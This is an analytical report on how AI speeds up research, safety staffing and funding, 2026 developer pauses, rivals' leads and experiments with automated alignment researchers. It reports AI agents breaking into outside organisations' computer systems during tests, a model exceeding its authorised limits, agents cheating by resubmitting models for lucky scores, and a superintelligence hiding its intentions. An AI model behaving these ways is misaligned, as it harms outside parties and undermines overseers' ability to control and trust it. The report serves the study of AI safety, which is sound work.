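The laboratories report much heavier use of AI than METR recorded in its trials. OpenAI (2026) reports that its median researcher made only modest use of AI agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked.

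These figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful adds as much to them as one that solves a problem. OpenAI's separate figures on success are more informative. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents complete doubled between March and October but was still just under half, so someone still has to check the work and deal with the failures.

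Epoch found that the value of this use was recently doubling about every month. This growth cannot last long, because a quantity that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year, while the computing power of newly added chips grows 2.5-fold. OpenAI will soon have to slow the growth, make its agents need much less computing power, or take chips away from customers and experiments.

Anthropic's internal index, which METR examined in the autumn, is closer to a measure of results. Progress on it nearly doubled in speed. AI assistance may have contributed, but so may a large increase in computing power, since Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to compare teams with similar computing power but different access to AI.

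Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research might make its models advance faster than it can develop the corresponding safety measures (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026)). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast.

AI laboratories sometimes speed up their research with models they have not yet released. OpenAI's spending on agents rose sharply in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that this was when its staff got access to the model it released to customers in September as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers could use the model for more than a month before anyone outside the company. Part of the rise in spending may reflect a higher price per token for the newer model rather than more work.

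When a laboratory sells an AI tool that anyone can buy, its rivals, university researchers and safety researchers can all work faster. If it keeps a model for internal use, only the laboratory speeds up, which lengthens its lead and leaves everyone less time for safety research. A rule that delayed the sale of new models would not change this unless it also reduced the revenue that pays for the laboratory's chips.

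Selling a model can slow internal research for a while, because researchers' agents cannot use the chips that serve customers. A laboratory with enough investor money might therefore move faster if it sold less. Anthropic could not do this for long, because it now relies on customers to pay for its computing.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Improvements usually become harder to find as the easy ones run out. AI that helps researchers work faster will therefore keep progress accelerating only if it speeds up research by more than the difficulty rises.

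If each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before, and also makes research *a* times as fast, then each doubling takes 1.6/*a* times as long as the previous one. The time per doubling therefore shrinks only if *a* is greater than 1.6.

| Effect of each doubling on research speed | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (a = 1) | 12 months | 19.2 months | 30.7 months |
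| 1.4 times as fast | 12 months | 13.7 months | 15.7 months |
| 1.8 times as fast | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |

In the middle row, progress still slows down, but it is much faster than it would have been without AI, so safety researchers lose time. In the bottom row, each doubling comes sooner than the last until a limit such as the supply of chips holds progress back. Even in the top row, laboratories can keep up the pace by adding more staff and computing power every year, which is one reason why steady progress at the frontier does not show how much AI is contributing.

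The published figures don't show which row is closest to reality. OpenAI's spending on agents shows only that *a* could have risen. METR's trials measured speed on individual tasks, with tools that are now old. To estimate *a*, a laboratory would have to measure how much faster its whole research programme moves after each new model, with computing power held constant, and check whether the gain grows from one model to the next.

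## Records of safety work under competition

How much safety research gets done before advanced AI arrives depends on when it arrives, but also on how many people do the research and whether competing developers give them time to test models and act on the results.

### Staff, papers and money

There is no official count of AI safety researchers. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He counted mainly people at organisations that work explicitly on AI safety, so he probably missed many academics who study the reliability of AI but don't call their work AI safety.

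On these figures, the number of technical safety researchers grew by about 26 per cent a year. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity, measured by electricity use, roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. The resources for building models therefore grew much faster than the number of people studying how to control them. The two rates don't show how far safety research fell behind, because people and chips are different inputs and AI tools may let each researcher do more.

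Publication counts use a broader definition of safety research. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, which uses software to sort papers by topic, found in 2024 that the number of AI safety papers had grown by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, or about a third each year. They still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. The true share may be lower, because leading developers keep much of their capabilities work private.

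Grants for safety research are tiny compared with developers' budgets. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research over five months. OpenAI's costs that year were about $93 million a day. *The end of voluntary pauses*, a February 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, lists a call for proposals from Schmidt Sciences that offered $5 million or more for research on risks from frontier systems. It also reports that OpenAI had just raised $110 billion. These comparisons exclude developers' own spending on safety, which is probably much larger than the grants, but developers do not publish it.

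Developers can also promise resources and not deliver them. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that share. OpenAI disbanded the team that month after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products.

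### Time for testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors.

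OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts can be true. Automation speeds up tests for known dangers but helps less with dangers nobody has thought of. A one-week test would have missed anything that took two months to find in GPT-4. METR had more time, receiving an early version of o3 three weeks before release.

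OpenAI's later practice is mixed. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical", the highest level of danger in its safety framework, according to Reuters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that level for cybersecurity on 1 September. The company began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first public warning, with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. At the end of September, however, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

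Frequent testing can leave less time for thorough testing. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months' worth of improvements to six. It had found that the shorter interval made its teams favour frequent tests over comprehensive ones.

Some tests take too long no matter how many people work on them. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) explained that the results were ambiguous, partly because studies of this kind take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Each new model makes the last trial less relevant, and extra staff cannot recover this lost serial time, because they can run more trials side by side but cannot make cells grow faster.

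Independent testers may have to wait until an open-weight model is released to test it. AISI planned to run its cyber tests on Kimi K3 after Moonshot had published the weights, by which point nobody could withdraw the model if the results were bad.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and described it as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause whenever safeguards were not ready.

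Competition at first helped spread the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these policies. Anthropic calls this a race to the top, in which companies compete to be safer.

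On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against theft of its model weights, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt protection strong enough to stop a hostile state.

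Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It wrote that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Scott Alexander used nearly the same premise in 2015 to argue that OpenAI should not publish its work, while Anthropic uses it to argue for staying at the frontier.

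Anthropic also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety.
- Some of the safeguards it would need for future models might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

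Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, added that the old pledge pressured staff to understate what their models could do, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a costly pause.

Writers disagree about whether the old pledge was unconditional. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company could always revise the policy, but he accepts that it was easy to think the policy was a binding promise. One critic, commenting on his post, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy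 did bind them.

Critics objected for different reasons. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's account, accepted the logic but said Anthropic was playing word games when it said it "cannot" make commitments that it could make and chooses not to. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was giving up on firm barriers to release. Commenters on Karnofsky's post pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to make a lot of money from its success, and that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at will. Anthropic issued another version of the policy five weeks later, on 2 April.

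Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company would lose its credibility to talk about risk if it stopped training frontier models while others continued. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a pledge that Anthropic probably would not have kept. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals.

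The strongest evidence about competition is the rule that replaced the pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor close to such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Under these rules, Anthropic will wait less time if a competitor without strong safeguards catches up.

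Other developers have reached similar positions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

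The change may also have reduced the value of earlier safety work. One commenter on Karnofsky's post guessed that about 60 per cent of the field's people and money had gone into tests for dangerous abilities and the commitments attached to them. Others thought this was too high, and METR disputed how many people it had drawn away from other safety research. Governments and the public can still learn from the tests what models can do, but a test meant to trigger a pause achieves less if the developer will continue anyway.

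### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. AI agents from both companies had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions that OpenAI's agents did this. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause.

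| Developer | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber tests with outside partners and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

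Both companies used the time mainly to improve security and their control over their own models. OpenAI also held back internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, and Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. This work was useful, but most of it was repair after failures rather than research on how to control much stronger systems.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks without collapsing. OpenAI's revenue still grew quickly in the quarter that included them, helped by price cuts and new products. By November it had launched its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, about a month or two later than planned.

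The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses are weaker evidence that a company can slow down while its rivals do not, because the two companies paused at around the same time. The pauses were also short and partial. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier advances about half a point in two weeks. That is far less than the uncertainty in any model's score, so no public measurement could show whether the August pause delayed frontier progress.

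### Pausing for longer than the lead

Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of its only rival and pauses for six months to test a control method. In months of progress at the usual speed, the rival starts at 0 and the leader at 4. Without the pause, the leader would reach 10 after six months.

If the rival progresses independently, it draws level after four months and reaches 6 by the time the leader resumes. The leader is then two months behind, and the frontier is at 6 instead of 10, a delay of four months. Against such a rival, a leader that pauses alone cannot delay the frontier by more than its original lead, however long it pauses.

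A rival that depends on the leader's outputs and published methods would also slow down if the leader paused. Suppose the rival is four months behind and gets half of its progress from the leader. During a six-month pause, it would make only three months of progress. The leader would still be a month ahead, and the pause would have delayed the frontier by the full six months.

| Rival's speed during the pause | Rival's position after six months | Who is ahead | Delay to the frontier |
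|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 | The rival, by two months | 4 months |
| Two thirds | 4 | Neither | 6 months |
| Half | 3 | The leader, by one month | 6 months |

A dependent rival might not slow down immediately, because it can keep learning from models the leader has already released. If it continued at full speed for two months and then dropped to half speed, it would catch up with the leader just as the pause ended (2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4).

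The evidence favours the independent case for the leading closed developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own methods and a lot of computing power, and in late November 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had similar scores. If either company had paused alone, the other could have continued at nearly full speed, and progress at the frontier would hardly have slowed. Anthropic's current policy fits this case, since the company would end a pause before it lost its lead.

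Developers of open-weight models probably depend on the leaders more. They have much less computing power, and the three that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude allegedly used more than 24,000 fake accounts to do it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is much worse than American models at attacking software. One possible reason is that a model learns little from distilling another model that refuses to answer. But these developers also invent their own methods, and nobody has measured how fast they would advance without a leader to copy.

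A pause would therefore achieve the most if all the frontier developers took part. The relevant lead would then be their joint lead over everyone else, and the followers would probably slow down too.

### Amodei's call for an extra year or two

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development enough to gain an extra year or two. He proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

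The third step matters because of how much the followers would have to slow down. If the frontier developers are six months ahead of the open-weight developers and pause for a year, they stay ahead only if the followers drop to less than half their current speed. For a two-year pause, the followers would have to drop to less than a quarter. Without better models to copy, followers might slow to half speed, but a larger drop is hard to believe without an agreement that includes China.

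Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay a product voluntarily, but it does not address Amodei's concern about what happens when a competitor chooses not to. President Trump objected on different grounds, saying the United States would not put the brakes on AI, CBS News reported.

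A practical objection is that factories would keep making chips during a pause in training. At the recent growth rate, the computing power of newly added chips would be 2.5 times as high after a year, so developers could train much larger models as soon as they resumed. That would undo some of the delay, unless the agreement also limited how quickly they could scale up.

On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which limits how fast a company may develop AI. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks.

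Development has continued since October, with OpenAI's new flagship and Anthropic's share sale both coming in November. Individual companies still sometimes delay their own work, as Anthropic did when it put off training a new model over security concerns. Such a delay is much easier to arrange than a year's slowdown across the industry, because a company can do it without anyone else's agreement.

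### How much warning the open lag gives

A developer can also use its lead to warn others. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that if closed models are under control but open ones are dangerous, the closed developers will have about six months to warn everyone, prepare and plan. AISI measured a similar lag between closed and open models, four to seven months on cyber tasks, but concluded that defenders have only a short time to prepare before anyone can use today's best hacking abilities without safeguards.

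Which reading is right depends on how long preparation takes. A hospital network that needs five months to replace its vulnerable software would have three months to spare if the lag were eight months, but would be exposed for a month if it were four. AISI's reading is more convincing for organisations like this, because many are slow to act and the lag has been shrinking. To make full use of the warning, they also need access to the strongest closed models, whose cyber abilities developers increasingly restrict to selected users.

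Alexander relies less on early preparation than his six-month lag might suggest. He expects governments to ignore the danger from open models until criminals cause a small disaster, and then to react strongly. He admits that AI may improve so fast that a large disaster comes first. He also makes an exception for superintelligence, which would try to hide its intentions until it was ready, and he thinks preparing for it could take years of research. A six-month lag is long enough for emergency repairs but far too short for that research.

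The warning can be longer for the most difficult attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3 could not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tests. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in about 20.

Once an open model acquires a dangerous ability, its safeguards offer little protection. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and potentially dangerous biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. It found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but might resist attempts to trick it better than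 other Chinese open-weight models. Anyone who runs an open model's weights can remove even good safeguards.

Developers of open-weight models can give others more time to prepare by delaying publication. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, so defenders had longer to fix their software.

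## Experiments on safety research with capable and open models

The spread of AI also gives safety researchers stronger assistants and more models to study. If these speed up the work enough, researchers could learn as much in fewer years. This depends mainly on how much of the work AI can take over and how much has to be done in sequence.

### When safety work is most useful

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) weighs doing this work early against waiting. The main reason to wait is what Ord, a philosopher, calls nearsightedness. People see distant dangers poorly, so early researchers may study the wrong problem, or struggle with one that later tools would make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Training people, raising money and correcting a field's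 direction are worth more early, because their benefits build up over time. Research with many steps that must be done one after another is also worth more early. Ord was least certain about the importance of this sequential work, since the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

Experts surveyed at the time estimated that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. If only a few years now remain, Ord's reasoning supports direct research, because researchers can see the problem much more clearly and have little time to recruit and train others.

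Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks safety research lacks serial time more than anything else. In his example, making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, losing two years makes success impossible, even if the world gains all 900 divisible person-years in exchange.

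Soares thinks the work of observing how current models behave can mostly be divided among researchers, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds mostly has to happen one step after another. He points to mathematics and physics, where researchers have often built on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation replaced those concepts. He has also noticed that talented newcomers to safety research usually start new directions instead of helping to finish existing ones. But he made up the numbers in his illustration, and nobody knows whether AI safety needs such a conceptual revolution.

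Christiano thinks the most effective safety research needs systems that are close to being dangerous, which favours doing the work later. For example, one commenter on his defence of RLHF had expected methods in which AIs debate each other, or break a problem into parts, to start working on a mid-sized model in the GPT-3 family. That guess was too low by a factor of about 100 in scale, so researchers could have worked on something else until larger models existed.

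Another commenter objected that reckless developers can also use an AI that generates and checks ideas, and that such an AI becomes harder to trust as it becomes more capable. Strong models therefore improve safety only if careful researchers gain more from them than reckless developers do, or can act on what they learn before reckless developers catch up. Even a safety method that works doesn't control the AI of a developer who doesn't use it.

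### A worked example

Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of safety research a year, and AI triples this in the last stage before superintelligence.

| Research time | Length of last stage | Output before it | Output during it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 2 years | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 6 years | 2 years | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 6 years | 1 year | 500 | 300 | 800 |

Losing two early years reduces the total by 200 units, and halving the last stage reduces it by another 200. To produce 1,200 units in six years, AI would have to multiply output by four if the last stage lasts two years, or by seven if it lasts one.

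A safety method that requires four successive two-year studies takes eight years to develop. In six years researchers can finish only three of the studies, however much research they produce in total. Raising total output from 800 units to 8,000 does not help, because the extra output goes into other projects.

AI could make the fourth study possible only by speeding up each study. If the last stage lasted two years, researchers would finish two studies in the first four years and have to do the other two at double speed. If it lasted one year, they would have to work at triple speed. AI can shorten a study by writing its code in minutes, but this would hardly shorten a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported.

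Epoch AI similarly argues that, for technological progress in general, extra research effort helps only to the extent that people can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Teams of AI agents are one way to do this, so AI may raise the limit on how much extra effort helps, as well as being subject to it.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Most experiments on using AI to help with safety research concern *alignment*, the part of the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that retrains models to reduce particular faults. The agent reduced political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and some jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

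The following month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment on a small version of a much harder problem, how people could supervise an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and researchers measure how much of the stronger model's potential the teaching brings out:

share of gap recovered = (score after teaching − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

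Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on programming, which they had not used to develop it. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks the trial may have been too simple, but warns that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

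In August Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. They handled each failure separately:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a way to retrain a small open-weight model. A monitor rejected any method that copied a stronger model or used the test data.
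3. Each approved method ran for about 30 minutes on one graphics card.
4. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly worsened.
5. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each benchmark was the percentage by which it closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and his colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third gets 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent on an ordinary average.

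The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience also proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents learned from roughly 150 scored methods. The highest of many noisy scores also usually overstates how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise gave their scores a standard deviation of three points,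 the top score would be about eight points too high.

The results on deception can also give the wrong impression. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and six human researchers closed 20 per cent, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average of all the human proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, which implies that the best human proposal closed at least about two thirds of the gap.

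The study's earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (the later title omits "reliably"), shows that the improvements came with lower scores for following instructions. These scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities missed these drops because it could detect only those larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and his colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

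The agents mostly refined published ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used one known technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Without the survey of published research, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap instead of 29.4 per cent, although this comparison is based on single runs. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference on average. This is good evidence that AI can speed up the part of safety research that can be divided up, but little evidence about the conceptual work that Soares considers serial.

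A further trial tested whether a weaker AI can help align a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of its safety gap. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. This is impressive for such a small effort, but the agent was trying to improve results on the same type of automated audit that produced both scores. Anthropic has published the code for its main experiments, but no independent team appears to have replicated them yet.

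### Problems whose answers are hard to check

Chen and his colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure. Three months earlier, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at AISI warned about alignment research on problems that benchmarks can't measure. They argue that automated research could lead people to believe that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research are honest.

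They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An example is deciding what a test on a small model implies about a much stronger one. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers does not solve this, because it removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers would not think to look for.

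Large amounts of research by AI agents could add less evidence than people expect, because the agents share the same weights and training. Suppose three studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent. If all three depend on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance stays at 10 per cent, and more studies with the same assumption would not lower it.

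In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a mistake about a very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrects it. They see two possible solutions, both unproven. Researchers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or find ways to break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

After Anthropic's models broke into outside computer systems, the company found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour. Agents that work to improve audit scores cannot be relied on to fix failures the audits do not measure.

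In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had worked on those papers to grade the answers. One question, from AISI researchers, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI credit and access to graphics cards.

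The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent.

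This test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, but stronger models have come out since. In November, METR found that none of the tests its staff had asked newer models to design were useful, which suggests that the weakness remains.

Claude Opus 4.8 did well in Chen's experiment and badly in this one, so the type of task probably matters more than the model's general ability. Suppose half of the 100 yearly units in the earlier example come from research with a clear score and half from research without one. In a two-year last stage, AI multiplies yearly output of the first kind by ten and leaves the second unchanged. Cutting the total time from eight years to six then reduces the first kind by 8 per cent, from 1,300 units to 1,200, and the second by 25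 per cent, from 400 to 300. AI help would make up for little of the lost time on the problems that are hardest to check.

AI will probably speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because capabilities research usually has clear scores. Bostrom expected faster progress to leave less time for safety if this happened.

### What researchers have done with open weights

Researchers can test a closed model's answers through a paid service, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that some questions require direct access to the model's parameters. Tse and his colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open-weight models.

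In an August 2026 study summarised in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues used this access to examine *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about the internal states of other models. They built oracles from two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one with an artificial fixation on Italian food and the other with a fixation on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it came from but detected the other one. The same pattern appeared in 20 models with secret words.

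An AI inspector built from a faulty model may therefore fail to detect that model's faults, an example of the shared errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The experiment required altered copies of a model and access to their internal states, which ordinary paid services do not provide.

The experiments on automated research also relied on open weights, because the agents had to retrain their target models. These experiments were part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, which uses open-weight models for all its projects even though Anthropic has closed models of its own. Small open models are quick to retrain, and outsiders can repeat experiments done on them.

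Commercial and open releases thus help safety researchers in different ways. The capable assistant in these experiments was a closed model that anyone can pay to use, and it worked on small open models. Researchers would lose the assistant under a rule against selling strong models, and a rule against publishing weights would deprive outsiders of many of the models they can examine and alter.

### Small models and large ones

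After DeepSeek published R1 in 2025, one participant in an online debate said that safety researchers had barely used the weights of R1 or DeepSeek-V3. They preferred an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, or Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ. Another participant replied that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and would probably move to somewhat larger models.

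The 2026 experiments suggest that both were right.

| Experiment | Open-weight models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model teaching a stronger one (Anthropic) | Two Qwen models | 0.5 and 4 billion |
| Ten alignment failures, main runs (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma and Olmo | About 2 to 7 billion |
| Ten failures at once (Chen and colleagues) | GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 | 32 and 72 billion |
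| Personas project (Kirgis and colleagues) | Mainly Qwen | 3 to 14 billion |

Researchers have begun to use models of around 70 billion parameters, but none of these experiments retrained a model close in size to GLM-5.2 (753 billion) or Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). These few experiments don't cover the whole field, and other teams may have used the largest models. AISI, CAISI and SaferAI have tested large open models, but mainly to find out what the models can do or will refuse to do, which doesn't require changing their parameters.

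Cost is an obvious reason. Each method in Chen's main experiment needed a single H200 graphics card, with 141 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's compressed weights alone would fill ten of these cards, and retraining a model takes much more memory than storing it. Tse and colleagues also note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

Most of the parameter-level safety research in these examples used models well below the frontier, and publishing such models would do little to help a rival catch up. Developers could preserve much of the benefit to safety research by publishing small models and withholding their largest ones. Some small models depend on large ones, but DeepSeek could have published its distilled models without publishing R1.

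The case for publishing larger models will become stronger if important faults appear only in them, or if methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Anthropic failed to reproduce its April result on Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that the second problem may occur. Chen's methods did work on models 4.7 times larger, but Kimi K3 is 400 times the size of the largest model in the main runs. Outside researchers would need computing power as well as the weights to find out whether such methods still work at that scale.

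## Surveys and forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

Researchers estimate when advanced AI will arrive by surveying experts, running forecasting contests and building models. The estimates range from next year to the end of the century, partly because forecasters mean different things by "advanced AI".

### The main forecasts

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish on machine learning about when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and its median date was 2059. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered nearly identical questions for the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the median date was 2047.

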